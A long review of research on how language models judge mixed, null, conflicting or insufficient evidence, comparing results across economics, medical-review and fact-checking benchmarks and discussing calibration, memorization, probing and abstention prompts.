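The models were much better at predicting directions than the other two labels. When they had only the setting to go on, they found 14 percent of the mixed results in economics and 25 percent in finance, both below the 35 percent average for "mixed". They found about half when the prompt included another study, even one with a false label. Copying can't explain this, because the false label was "mixed" in at most a third of those cases. The prompt's mention that examples can have different signs may contribute, but these questions also come from a different selection of papers.

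A model that answers "mixed" here is making a prediction, because it is given only a description of where and how the researchers looked for an effect. Low scores on "mixed" therefore don't show that a model would overlook a conflict between results it was given.

### When a related study found something else

In 124 of the 415 pairs in the related-study task, the two papers have different labels. The models got 44.27 percent of these right, compared with 87.74 percent when the labels agreed. Lee and colleagues also asked the same questions without the related study and with an unrelated finding in its place, and found that the related study explains only part of the gap.

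| Labels of the two related studies | No other study | Unrelated study | Related study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same (291 pairs) | 83.32 | 79.42 | 87.74 |
| Different (124 pairs) | 55.81 | 51.83 | 44.27 |

The pairs with different labels were harder even without the related study in the prompt. Adding it lowered scores by a further 11.54 points, or 17.26 points where the two papers found opposite directions. The models then repeated the related study's label in 44.06 percent of these cases, almost exactly as often as they gave the right answer.

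An unrelated finding lowered accuracy by about 4 points in both rows, so extra text by itself lowers accuracy. Weighted by the size of the rows, accuracy was 75.1 percent with no other study, 71.2 percent with an unrelated one and 74.8 percent with a related one. The relevance of the finding added about 3.6 points, which roughly made up for the distraction, so a related finding didn't improve accuracy overall.

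Relying on the related study is reasonable up to a point, since copying its label would be right for 70 percent of the pairs, but a model also has to notice when the new setting gives a reason to depart from it. Some models do this far better than average. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 80.6 percent of the pairs with different labels right and Claude Opus 4.6 got 66.1 percent, while the small open model Qwen3 8B got 13.7 percent. The top two are among the newest of the 19 models, so the averages probably understate what current systems can do.

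False labels also strongly affected predictions. In 49 percent of cases, a model's prediction changed depending on which of the three possible false labels it saw. In one published example, GPT-5.2 saw a minus sign attached to a study that had found that government spending raises output. It still predicted an increase in the new setting, but explained the false result by saying that the earlier study assumed a different mix of monetary and fiscal policy. A model that can explain any label this fluently may give a convincing rationale whether or not it has weighed the finding.

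Three economists also answered ten questions per task. The table compares their accuracy, in percent, with the average for the 12 closed models (those that only their developers can run) on the same questions.

| Task | Economists | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, economics | 35.6 | 55.8 |
| Prediction, finance | 70.0 | 91.7 |
| Related study, all pairs | 70.0 | 68.9 |
| Related study, different labels | 47.2 | 36.3 |
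| False label | 23.3 | 50.3 |

These samples are too small to rank people against models, but the economists did somewhat better than the models when two real findings differed and much worse when the label was false. Trained people may also accept a stated result without question when nobody warns them it could be false, so the false-label task partly measures suspicion of the prompt rather than understanding of economics.

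On subsets of 100 questions, raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to low improved accuracy on false labels and on pairs with different labels. Raising it further, or turning on extended thinking for Claude Haiku, lowered accuracy on false labels by 9.7 points on average and increased agreement with the false label by the same amount. Instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) made more of a difference. The tuned versions of Qwen3 beat the untuned versions by 20 points on false labels and 5 points in the related-study task.

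### Confidence and missing context

For one older model, GPT-4o, Lee and colleagues also checked calibration in the prediction task. They used the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

Here $B_m$ is one group of answers and $N$ is the total number of answers. The error was 0.839 for finance questions whose reference answer is the null label and 0.743 for economics questions whose reference answer is "mixed". GPT-4o was very confident in many wrong answers.

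These figures still don't establish that it was badly calibrated, because each covers only questions with the same right answer. Suppose a model answers "plus" to 100 similar questions with 90 percent confidence, and "plus" is right for 90 of them and the null label for 10. The model is perfectly calibrated, but on the 10 null questions alone its accuracy is zero and its calibration error is 0.9. A rare label will nearly always look badly calibrated by this method.

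In another test of GPT-4o, Lee and colleagues deleted the description of the setting and added "Unknown" to the permitted answers. GPT-4o answered "Unknown" to only 6.8 percent of the economics questions and 9.4 percent of the finance questions. But guesses without the setting are often right. On 273 questions from the related-study task, the 19 models averaged 68.0 percent accuracy without the setting and 73.6 percent with it. At 68 percent accuracy, answering beats abstaining even if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains. The experiment didn't specify any penalty for wrong answers.

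### Weighing medical studies

A model given the studies should need to guess less. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedEvidence, a benchmark of 284 questions from 100 reviews by Cochrane, a non-profit organisation whose volunteer clinicians assess and combine the studies on a medical question. The model receives the abstracts or full texts of the studies behind each conclusion and has to say whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another.

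There are five permitted answers. "Higher" and "lower" are directional labels, and "no difference" is the null label. "Uncertain effect" means that the reviewers analysed the data but couldn't reach a definite conclusion, while "insufficient data" means that no study had enough data on the question to analyse. Both fall under the insufficient-evidence label.

Counting the studies on each side isn't enough to find the answer. In one question, three trials compare continuous chest compressions with compressions interrupted for rescue breathing when untrained bystanders give CPR. None of the trials found a significant difference in survival to hospital discharge. When the reviewers pooled them, survival was 1.21 times as high with continuous compressions, with a confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.46. The correct answer is therefore "higher", but a model answered "no difference" because the two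 methods had similar survival rates in all three trials.

The best of the 25 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviews on 62.4 percent of the questions, followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4 percent. Three clinicians not involved in the project each answered 20 questions from the same material, taking about ten minutes per question, and averaged 71.7 percent. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The average over all 25 models reflects formatting failures as well as judgement, because several models often failed to return one of the five answers in the required form and one always failed.

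Across the models, accuracy was highest for "higher" and "lower", slightly worse for "no difference" and "insufficient data", and worst for "uncertain effect", on which every model did poorly. Even models with an overall accuracy of at least 40 percent seldom answered "uncertain effect" and often confused it with "no difference".

A question about Covid-19 in schools shows the confusion. One study compared daily testing with ten days of isolation for pupils and staff who had been in contact with a case. The ratio of symptomatic infection rates was 0.96, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.22, so the data fit anything from a fall of a quarter to a rise of about a fifth. The reviewers had called the effect uncertain because the interval was wide and test results were missing. The ratio also doesn't answer the question, which covers all infections and not only symptomatic ones. None of the models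 answered correctly. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", treating a non-significant result as proof of no effect, a mistake Halsey also reports in scientific papers.

DeepSeek V3 also erred in the other direction, answering "uncertain effect" where reviewers had concluded "no difference". In one case, three trials tested a device that closes a hole in the heart. None found a significant reduction in strokes in its main analysis, though one did in secondary analyses that didn't follow the original assignment of patients. Most models agreed with the reviewers. DeepSeek V3's answer could still be defended, because the line between the two labels depends on how reviewers judge the evidence, and the clinicians agreed with one another only moderately.

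The prompt listed the five answers without defining them, which made this distinction harder to draw. DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20 points with a longer prompt that had the models grade each study's design before answering but still didn't define the answers. With three worked examples, accuracy rose from 44.8 to 63.2 percent for Llama 4 Maverick and from 56.4 to 61.9 percent for GPT-4.1 mini, but fell from 62.4 to 57.5 percent for DeepSeek V3. Some of the weakness on "uncertain effect" may therefore come from unclear instructions. Further training on medical text didn't improve accuracy in any of the comparisons between a general model and its medical version, so learning more medicine evidently doesn't teach a model when to withhold a direction.

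Models were more accurate when reviewers had rated the evidence as more certain, on the usual scale of high, moderate, low and very low. Polzak and colleagues take this as a sign that models lack scepticism towards weak studies. They may be right, but "uncertain effect" conclusions are concentrated at the low end of the scale, so a model that avoids this answer will be less accurate there however well it judges the studies.

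Agreement between the studies appears to matter even more. DeepSeek V3 was right on 92.45 percent of questions when each study, taken alone, supported the review's answer, and on 41.21 percent when none did. However, DeepSeek V3 also produced the labels for which answer each study supported, and two clinicians agreed with those labels 74 percent of the time. For a question with a single study, the comparison is almost circular, because "agreement" means that DeepSeek V3 had already given the right answer based on that study.

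Accuracy also declined steadily for more recent reviews, except those from 2023 and 2024. Models may have memorized some of the older reviews, but the kinds of question also change from year to year. Most of the 2024 questions rest on evidence of high or moderate certainty, which helps explain the recovery.

### Memory, rare labels and the contents of "mixed"

A model that has read a paper in training can recall its result without reasoning about the direction of the effect. To see how common this is, Lee and colleagues showed the models 68 descriptions from the prediction task and asked for the title, an author and the journal. The closed models named all three correctly for 22.7 percent of the papers on average, and the open models for 0.6 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model overall, did so for 77.9 percent. Naming a paper was not reliably associated with predicting its result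 correctly in any model. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to name only 15 papers, which leaves few for comparison, and a model can remember a finding without remembering who published it.

Newer papers are a better check for memorization. On 101 pairs whose target paper came out after August 2025, the 12 closed models scored an average of 4.67 points lower than on the main set, while the 7 open models scored 1.01 points higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 90.6 to 82.2 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 76.4 to 55.5 percent. Memory may explain part of these declines, although the new set also draws on a wider range of papers. Gemini's accuracy on the newer papers suggests that recall isn't the main source of its score. But these overall figures mostly reflect questions about direction, so memory might still explain Gemini's success on null and mixed results.

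Polzak and colleagues tested five models on MedEvidence without giving them the studies. DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell from 62.4 to 32.4 percent and GPT-4.1 mini's from 56.4 to 42.8 percent. Random guessing among the five answers would score 20 percent. The models clearly used the evidence when they had it, though some could also draw on what they had learned in training.

The rarity of null and mixed answers is harder to rule out as an explanation. Judging from the published EconCausal scores, only about 46 of the 415 questions in the related-study task have a null or mixed reference answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's macro-F1, an average that weights each label equally, is 0.84 in this task, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.62 to 0.92 because a handful of questions can change the score so much.

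When one label makes up a large share of the reference answers, a model can get many answers right by almost always choosing that label. In the economics part of the prediction task, Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, got 57.0 percent right with a macro-F1 of 0.183. If 57 percent of the reference answers are "plus", a model that always answers "plus" has an F1 of 2 × 0.57 / 1.57 = 0.73 for that label and zero for the other three, which averages to 0.18. Llama 3.2 1B apparently answered "plus" almost every time, yet it had a higher accuracy than two larger Llama models.

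The 19 percent recall for the null label may reflect the label's rarity as much as any tendency to avoid it, because a rare label is seldom the best guess when answers are scored on accuracy. Testing models on a balanced set of questions, or examining the probabilities they assign to each label, would help separate the two explanations.

"Mixed" also covers several patterns. Lee and colleagues list effects that differ between groups, change sign with the statistical method or institutional setting, are non-linear, or reverse over time. They suggest splitting the label in future versions. At present, a model could get credit for predicting a difference between rich and poor households when the study found a short-run loss and a long-run gain. In the sign algebra, many of these cases would have a definite direction once the question specified the group or the date.

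The prompt adds to the problem by defining "mixed" loosely, as an effect that "varies across subgroups or specifications", while the models that checked the data accepted the label only when the main results diverged. Nearly every effect varies a little between subgroups, so a model that took the prompt literally would overuse the label. But the tested models missed most of the mixed results in the prediction task, so the loose definition probably doesn't explain their low recall.

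### Evidence strength inside the model

A model's internal representations might also reflect that evidence is weak even when its answer does not. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) looked for such a signal in 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. The models read short medical claims without the studies behind them. For 20,611 of these claims, the strength of the evidence had been graded as high, moderate, low or very low.

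As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every token, a word or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that takes these numbers as its input. Tayebi Arasteh left the language models unchanged and trained a probe on the activations at the last token of each claim. If h is the list of activations, the probe gives grade k the probability

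$$p_k(h) = \frac{e^{\,w_k \cdot h + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{\,w_j \cdot h + b_j}}$$

The weights $w_k$ determine how much each activation counts for or against grade $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant. Training adjusts both until the probe gives high probabilities to the right grades on about 14,400 claims. A separate set of 3,093 claims is then used to test whether what the probe learned carries over to claims it hasn't seen.

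Tayebi Arasteh measured success mainly by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random claim with a given grade above a random claim without it. Guessing gives 50 percent, and the probes had a median of 71.8 percent. The probes picked the right grade for about 47 percent of claims. When prompted directly, the models gave the right grade for a median of 22.2 percent of claims, or 21.8 percent with eight examples. Six of the 22 models gave no usable grades without examples.

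This gap of about 25 points is less striking than it looks. Of the 3,093 test claims, 1,501 have the grade "low", so always answering "low" would score 48.5 percent, slightly more than the typical probe. The probe had also learned the unusual grading scheme from thousands of examples. About 96 percent of the graded claims come from a database of individual trials, where the grade depends on how a trial's automatically estimated risk of bias compares with that of the others. Trials in the most rigorous band are graded "moderate". A prompt containing one claim and four words to choose from doesn't include this information. Tayebi Arasteh notes that better prompts or light fine-tuning might narrow the gap.

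A successful probe shows that the activations contain information correlated with the grade, but not what that information is about. A classifier that used only the words and letter sequences in the claims, without a language model, reached an AUROC of 78.9, and adding the activations lowered that by 5.6 points. Probes trained on two grading systems and tested on a third scored 52.0, close to chance. Probes did best on the smallest model, at 75.7. These results suggest that the probes mostly picked up the vocabulary of different kinds of claim rather than whether the claims are true. On a set in which grade and truth were unrelated, the direction in the activations that tracked the grade predicted truth no better than chance.

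A probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Tayebi Arasteh tested this in six models by pushing their activations along the direction associated with stronger evidence as the models wrote. This changed the models' stated certainty no more than pushing in a random direction did.

The same method can flag claims with weak evidence. A probe trained to identify claims graded "low" or "very low" had a median AUROC of 69.2 and was right for 70.6 percent of claims. Flagging every claim would be right more often, because 72.9 percent of the test claims have one of those two grades. The probe is useful only for ranking claims so that a reviewer with limited time can start with the most doubtful, and a word-based classifier ranks them about as well.

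Weak evidence also isn't quite the same as insufficient evidence. The common scale puts one US health panel's findings of insufficient evidence under "low" and another's under "very low", the same grade as services that the second panel advises against. A probe trained on these grades can't distinguish "nobody knows whether this works" from "this doesn't work". To detect insufficient evidence, a probe would need the evidence as well as the claim. A test could use two versions of the record on California's wage law, one with the employment figures and one with equally long figures on something else, so that the probe couldn't rely on length alone.

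## Benchmarks: judging claims when evidence conflicts or is missing

Some fact-checking benchmarks test the two ambiguous labels better than EconCausal or MedEvidence do, because they label conflicting evidence and missing evidence separately. The main one is AVeriTeC (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), which consists of real claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated. For each claim, annotators wrote questions, answered them from web sources and chose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence/cherry-picking.

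Systems have done badly on the two ambiguous verdicts. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) reports that AVeriTeC's own baseline almost never got the conflicting verdict right, even when given the annotators' evidence. In the second shared task, a public competition on the dataset, no system scored above 0.1 on either ambiguous verdict. The competing systems also had to find their own evidence, so poor search may explain some of their low scores.

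### What "conflicting" covers in AVeriTeC

AVeriTeC's conflicting verdict combines two kinds of claim. In some, the evidence points both ways, which fits the mixed label. Others are cherry-picked: they are true but leave out context that would change the impression they give. An example in Xu's prompt is a claim that some statistic is at an all-time low this year, without mentioning its seasonal pattern. All the evidence may support such a claim, in which case a model that answers "supported" has read the evidence correctly, but AVeriTeC counts the answer as wrong.

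AVeriTeC's annotators reached an agreement of 0.619 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Xu points out that there is no separate figure for each verdict, which matters because conflicting claims are rare. The 500 claims in the development split comprise 305 refuted, 122 supported, 38 conflicting and 35 with not enough evidence. Suppose that two annotators use the four verdicts in these proportions and never agree that a claim is conflicting, but otherwise agree whenever they can. They disagree on 2 × 38 = 76 claims and agree on the other 424, or 84.8 percent. Chance alone would produce 44.2 percent agreement, so

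$$\kappa = \frac{0.848 - 0.442}{1 - 0.442} = 0.73$$

This is higher than AVeriTeC's actual overall kappa of 0.619, so the annotators could have reached that figure without agreeing at all about which claims are conflicting.

Xu tried to check these labels but completed only a trial round, in which two reviewers labelled the same 20 claims. One reviewer found a conflict to preserve in three claims and the other in two, with no claims in common. They agreed that the remaining 15 had no conflict to preserve. A separate reading of the claims without their evidence found that 9 of the 20 had no definite truth condition, mostly because they gave no date or used words such as "unfair" without a criterion. Twenty claims are too few to estimate an error rate, but the result is a reason to treat every score on this class as a measure of agreement with AVeriTeC's labels, which may be wrong.

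An older dataset shows where some of this disagreement comes from. *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, 2021) introduced the dataset later known as AmbiFC. Crowd workers turned yes-or-no search queries into claims, and others judged whether sections of a Wikipedia article supported or refuted them. For 15 percent of the claims, one section supported the claim and another refuted it. These conflicts often came from differences in place or time. For instance, "The legal drinking age is 18" is true in the United Kingdom but false in the United States.

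Agreement on the sections was only 0.361. Workers split between "supports" and "neutral" on 20,366 annotation tasks, between "refutes" and "neutral" on 10,778, and between "supports" and "refutes" on 6,248. They disagreed more often about whether a passage was evidence than about whether it supported or refuted the claim. Thorne and colleagues then used a statistical method to merge the judgements into single labels and dropped the most uncertain 5 percent. Dropping these makes scoring easier but removes some cases that a careful reader might well call "ambiguous".

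### Choosing one side of a conflict

Xu's study is the most detailed test of how models handle AVeriTeC's ambiguous labels. It uses 285 claims, of which 150 are labeled conflicting, 35 are labeled as having insufficient evidence, and 100 are labeled supported or refuted. The models, which Xu calls judges, received the evidence the annotators had collected, so they didn't have to search for it.

One claim is that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but also indicates that prolonged use of N95 masks could raise carbon dioxide levels in patients with lung disease. A panel of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini) answered "refuted" by majority vote, with an average confidence of 0.96, but AVeriTeC's label is "conflicting". Many readers would side with the panel, since the exception is narrow and raised carbon dioxide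 isn't the same as a lack of oxygen. Xu defines "Cherry-pick Override" as directional overcommitment, or choosing one side, on claims whose correct label is "conflicting".

The table shows how often the panel and four newer models overcommitted, and how often they were right on the supported and refuted claims. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Overcommitment, conflicting | Overcommitment, insufficient | Accuracy, supported or refuted |
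|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of three | 18.7 | 17.1 | 78 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3 | 8.6 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 87 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0 | 28.6 | 79 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3 | 20.0 | 68 |

Mistral Small 4 has the lowest overcommitment rate of the four single models on conflicting claims, partly because it uses the "conflicting" label freely. It also gave that answer on 18 percent of the supported and refuted claims. Small differences between models mean little. When Xu ran gpt-oss-120b through a different hosting service with the same prompt, 22 percent of its verdicts changed and its overcommitment rate was 39 percent instead of 48.

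Models overcommit when evidence is insufficient as well as when it conflicts. On the set that Xu built from Wikipedia passages before and after an edit, the four models overcommitted on 24 to 38 percent of conflicting claims, and three of them did so more often when evidence was insufficient. Most of the differences between the two conditions are uncertain, because the rates for insufficient evidence rest on only 35 claims. Overcommitment in both conditions would fit the theory that accuracy scoring teaches models to guess, but Xu didn't test that theory.

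The panel could nevertheless usually tell the two ambiguous labels apart. Of the 150 conflicting claims, it labeled 116 "conflicting" and only 6 "insufficient". Of the 35 claims with insufficient evidence, it labeled 24 "insufficient" and 5 "conflicting".

Xu then tested whether the models had missed the conflicts or had seen them and picked a side anyway. In a fresh context, Xu gave each model the claim and evidence again, but no verdicts to choose from. Xu asked whether the evidence included both material support and material refutation, and required a word-for-word quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both in 29 of the 44 conflicts where it had picked a side (66 percent), and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45 (62 percent). On claims where the models had correctly picked a side, they found both only 8 and 12 percent of the time, respectively, so they weren't simply agreeing with the question.

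Xu excluded the other two models because the test didn't work reliably on them. They found both sides in only 56 and 54 percent of the claims they had labelled conflicting, below the 70 percent minimum Xu had set in advance. The two models that passed could recognise the conflict when a prompt directed them to it, but they may not have noticed it while choosing a verdict.

In another experiment, the models listed the evidence on each side before giving a verdict. When GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 picked a side despite conflicting evidence, their lists included evidence against that side in 67 and 70 percent of cases, respectively. This is stronger support for Xu's interpretation, because in those cases the model had written down the opposing evidence before it picked a side.

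### What each remedy left behind

The simplest remedy is to offer a "conflicting" label. When the only options were "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", the panel answered "supported" or "refuted" on 88.7 percent of the conflicting claims. This fell to 18.7 percent with a prompt that offered "conflicting" and defined it in detail. Much of the improvement probably came from the detailed definition, as the four newer models still answered "supported" or "refuted" on about 60 percent of these claims when the prompt defined each label in only a few words.

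The table shows percent overcommitment on conflicting claims for three versions of the prompt and for the version in which the model lists the evidence first. The full prompt adds Xu's four conditions and three examples to the definition and rule.

| Judge | Brief gloss | Definition and rule against picking a side | Full prompt | Full prompt, evidence listed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 63.3 | 29.3 | 29.3 | 18.0 |
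| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64.4 | 33.6 | 30.0 | 22.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.1 | 61.7 | 48.0 | 38.9 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.3 | 46.7 | 21.3 | 25.0 |

The definition and rule were enough for GPT-5.6 Terra and nearly enough for Claude Sonnet 5. The two open-weight models needed the conditions and examples as well.

A detailed definition can also produce false conflicts. Xu's account is inconsistent, since one passage implies that the full prompt increases false "conflicting" labels and another implies that it reduces them. The published rates fit an increase better. With the full prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra labelled 9 percent of the supported and refuted claims "conflicting". If the reported 9-point change is an increase, the model gave none of these claims that label with the brief gloss. In that case, the full prompt prevented 51 false directions in Xu's sample and added 9 false conflicts.

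This trade-off is worthwhile when 150 claims are conflicting and 100 are not. But AVeriTeC's development split has 38 conflicting claims and 427 supported or refuted ones. At the same rates, the stronger definition would prevent about 13 conflicting claims from being labeled supported or refuted, but would cause about 38 supported or refuted claims to be labeled conflicting. Whether it helps therefore depends partly on how common real conflicts are.

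Listing the evidence first has a similar drawback. It prevented 17 false directions by GPT-5.6 Terra but added 11 false conflicts. For gpt-oss-120b, it prevented 14 false directions and added no false conflicts, which is a real gain in judgement. It didn't help Mistral Small 4.

Xu also tried filtering the panel's verdicts. The last column is both a count and a percentage because the sample contains exactly 100 supported and refuted claims.

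| Rule for giving a direction | Overcommitment on 150 conflicting claims | Correct on 100 supported or refuted claims |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 28 | 78 |
| Majority vote, unless any judge answers "conflicting" | 15 | 67 |
| Average confidence of at least 0.90 | 16 | 65 |
| No conflict found by a validator | 15 | 65 |
| Validator and confidence of at least 0.90 | 9 | 56 |

Each filter blocks about one correct direction for every false one. In a set with fewer conflicting claims, it would block many more correct directions than false ones.

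Majority voting can overrule a judge who withholds a direction. Xu examined 27 of the panel's 28 overcommitments. In 14 of them, all three judges had chosen the same direction, so another vote wouldn't have helped. In the other 13, one judge had withheld a direction and the other two had outvoted it. This happened with the claim that waving the British flag will lead to arrest. One judge noticed that the evidence described special public-order concerns in Northern Ireland, but the other two applied the general rule and answered "refuted".

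Confidence thresholds fail because the panel was nearly as confident when it overrode a conflict (0.90 on average) as when it correctly gave a direction (0.93). The face-mask verdict would have passed every threshold that Xu tried.

The validator is another prompted model, which splits a claim into parts and checks each one for conflict. It flagged 13 of the panel's 28 overcommitments, but also 21 of the 100 supported or refuted claims. One of those 21 was the claim that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg was known for a gruelling fitness regime. The evidence overwhelmingly supported it, but the validator found a conflict in a minor detail. When the validator alone chose the verdicts, accuracy on the supported and refuted claims fell from 78 to 39 percent, because it didn't separate the important parts of a claim from the minor ones.

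### Too much "not enough evidence"

Combining systems can easily produce the opposite error, over-abstention. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026) checked 2,035 scientific and clinical claims with two kinds of model: a small classifier trained to decide whether one sentence supports or contradicts another, and a prompted language model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. If the two disagreed, the combined system answered "not enough evidence".

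| Language model | Wrong verdicts corrected | Correct verdicts overridden | Macro-F1 alone | Macro-F1 combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 11 | 133 | 0.794 | 0.739 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 | 145 | 0.720 | 0.673 |
| Mistral 7B | 77 | 178 | 0.639 | 0.599 |

For Qwen3, the rule breaks even only if preventing a false direction is worth about 12 times as much as avoiding a needless abstention (133 ÷ 11). For Mistral, the weakest of the three, the figure is 2.3. Both figures are slight overestimates, because the rule also turned some false directions into abstentions that were still wrong, and the table doesn't count those as corrections.

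The rule failed mainly because the classifier was inaccurate. Only 37 percent of its labels were correct, and it identified just 5 percent of the claims that lacked evidence. It compared total support with total contradiction and left out the probability that a sentence was irrelevant. For one claim, irrelevance accounted for 97 percent of the weighted probability, but the classifier labelled the claim "support" because the rest contained slightly more support than contradiction. When the two systems disagreed, the language model was right at least 76 percent of the time.

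When Qwen3 and the classifier gave the same verdict, it was correct for 91 percent of the claims, compared with 81 percent for Qwen3 overall. Disagreement between them is a reasonable signal to send a claim to a person, but a poor indicator of whether the evidence is insufficient. The dataset probably exaggerates how much abstaining lowers accuracy, because every claim from one of its two sources was either supported or contradicted by the evidence, so each abstention there was an error. Accuracy fell by 17 to 19 points on that source and by only 1 to 3 on the other.

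Fixed checks on a model's answer can have the same effect. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced 34 errors in which their system labelled a supported or refuted claim "not enough information". In 33 of these cases, the model had received all the evidence it needed. The model itself declined to choose "supported" or "refuted" in 15 of them. In the other 18 it chose one, but the system's validation rules overturned its answer. On AVeriTeC claims, the rules lowered accuracy by six points.

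Some of the overturned verdicts were already wrong. For a claim that Labor Day can't honour workers' contributions, the model correctly reasoned that the evidence refuted it but entered "supported" as its verdict. The program found no supporting passage for this verdict and changed it to "not enough information". The check caught the inconsistency but replaced one wrong answer with another. Asking the model again might have produced the right one.

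A larger model can also abstain too often. Pavlíček and colleagues compared several open-weight models of different sizes on 300 AVeriTeC claims, supplying the evidence for each claim mixed with unrelated passages. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 got 186 verdicts right, and the 27-billion version got 156. When the larger model judged a claim supported or refuted, it was right slightly more often than the smaller one (81 percent against 75). But it answered "not enough information" on 151 claims, which was the correct label for only 45 of the 300.

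In one claim, two named men had thrown bacon at a mosque and received eight months in jail. The evidence described the men and their sentence but did not name them. The smaller model accepted this evidence as sufficient, but the larger one judged the claim neither supported nor refuted because the names were unconfirmed. Its judgment followed the prompt, which called for evidence of the whole claim. Pavlíček and colleagues had developed that prompt with the 9-billion-parameter model, so the result may reflect the prompt more than model size.

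This caution didn't extend to conflicts. Of the 45 conflicting claims in the sample, the smaller Qwen model recognised 7, two larger models recognised 1 each, and a fourth recognised none. A model can use "not enough information" far too often and still almost never use the mixed label, so training that only makes models withhold judgement more often may not fix this.

Counting abstentions also doesn't show whether a model had a good reason for them. Ling, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *WAKENLLM*, studied this with 2,840 reasoning problems, half of them solvable and half with too little information. They looked for solvable problems that the model answered "Unknown" and unsolvable problems where it couldn't explain why "Unknown" was right. They then prompted the model to reconsider, either by telling it that it had made an error or by guiding it through the conditions step by step.

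The extra prompting corrected between 4 and 69 percent of these cases, depending on the model and the problems. The six models were older ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and the highest figure came from Qwen 2.5 7B on abstract logic problems. Some "Unknown" answers thus reflect a failure to work through the problem. But once "Unknown" is ruled out, a model can guess between "true" and "false" and be right half the time, so not every correction shows recovered reasoning. Giving the models their own earlier reasoning to reflect on usually made them worse.

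### Which instructions help with which problem

Telling a model it may abstain helps mainly when evidence is missing. For conflicting evidence, an instruction that defined the conflict label and told the model not to pick a side helped in Xu's tests. Neither instruction reliably protects against a misleading passage that nothing else in the record contradicts.

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three small models the same questions with different sets of passages. When none of the passages contained the answer and the prompt told the models to abstain if they had too little information, they answered at most 3 percent of the questions. In the misleading condition, Setiawan replaced the correct answer in one passage with a false one and placed that passage among four unhelpful ones. For example, a passage about the singer Tami Lynn named Anne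 Archer instead. With the same instruction to abstain, the models answered 41.6 percent of these questions, and 63 percent of their answers repeated the planted error.

Asking the models to reason step by step about whether the evidence was sufficient made little difference. Another method had the model answer once with the passages and once from memory, and abstain if the two answers conflicted. This reduced the share of misleading questions the model answered to 13.3 percent, but it also discarded many correct answers to ordinary questions.

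Nothing in the passages for the misleading questions contradicts the false answer, so these questions don't test mixed evidence. Someone judging only the passages would have to say that they support "Anne Archer", so Setiawan's scoring requires outside knowledge that other tests tell the model to ignore. The failure still matters in practice, because real searches can return false passages. But the remedy is to check the source or find another one. Labeling the evidence mixed would be wrong, because the passages support only one side.

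Many questions are only partly answerable. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) presents 30 cases in which a user asks three things and the reference material covers one, two or all of them. Without extra instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71 percent of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B on 90 percent. When one added sentence told the models to answer only from the material and to say when it didn't cover something, the rates fell to 0 and 6 percent. However, Llama then withheld 7 percent of the answers that the material contained.

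Setiawan also tested Llama 3.1 8B, which answered fewer than 4 percent of the questions with missing evidence, even without a rule about when to abstain. But Setiawan's prompts always told the model to use only the passages, and the model had to mark every reply as an answer or an abstention. Simple instructions and an explicit option to abstain may therefore solve much of the missing-evidence problem, at least when the evidence is obviously missing.

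Most of the remaining errors in Mohammadi's test overstated the material. Answers turned "Many job sites prohibit bots" into a flat "no" and presented a test score that most programmes require as the score that is needed. Dropping words like "many" and "most" can also make a summary of mixed evidence appear to support one side. These errors are hard to count. When Claude Haiku 4.5 graded its own answers, it found unsupported additions in 2 percent of the covered parts, but a stronger grader found them in 17 percent.

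Another useful rule is that missing evidence doesn't refute a claim. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5 mini write encyclopedia articles from memory and used another model to check the articles' claims against Wikipedia. The checker labeled 68.4 percent of the claims supported, 1.2 percent refuted and 30.5 percent as having insufficient evidence. Counting every unsupported claim as false would have raised the reported error rate from 1.2 percent to nearly 32 percent. When a person reviewed 99 of the checker's verdicts, 33 of each kind, the number of refuted claims fell from 33 to 24, so the checker may still have labeled too many claims refuted.

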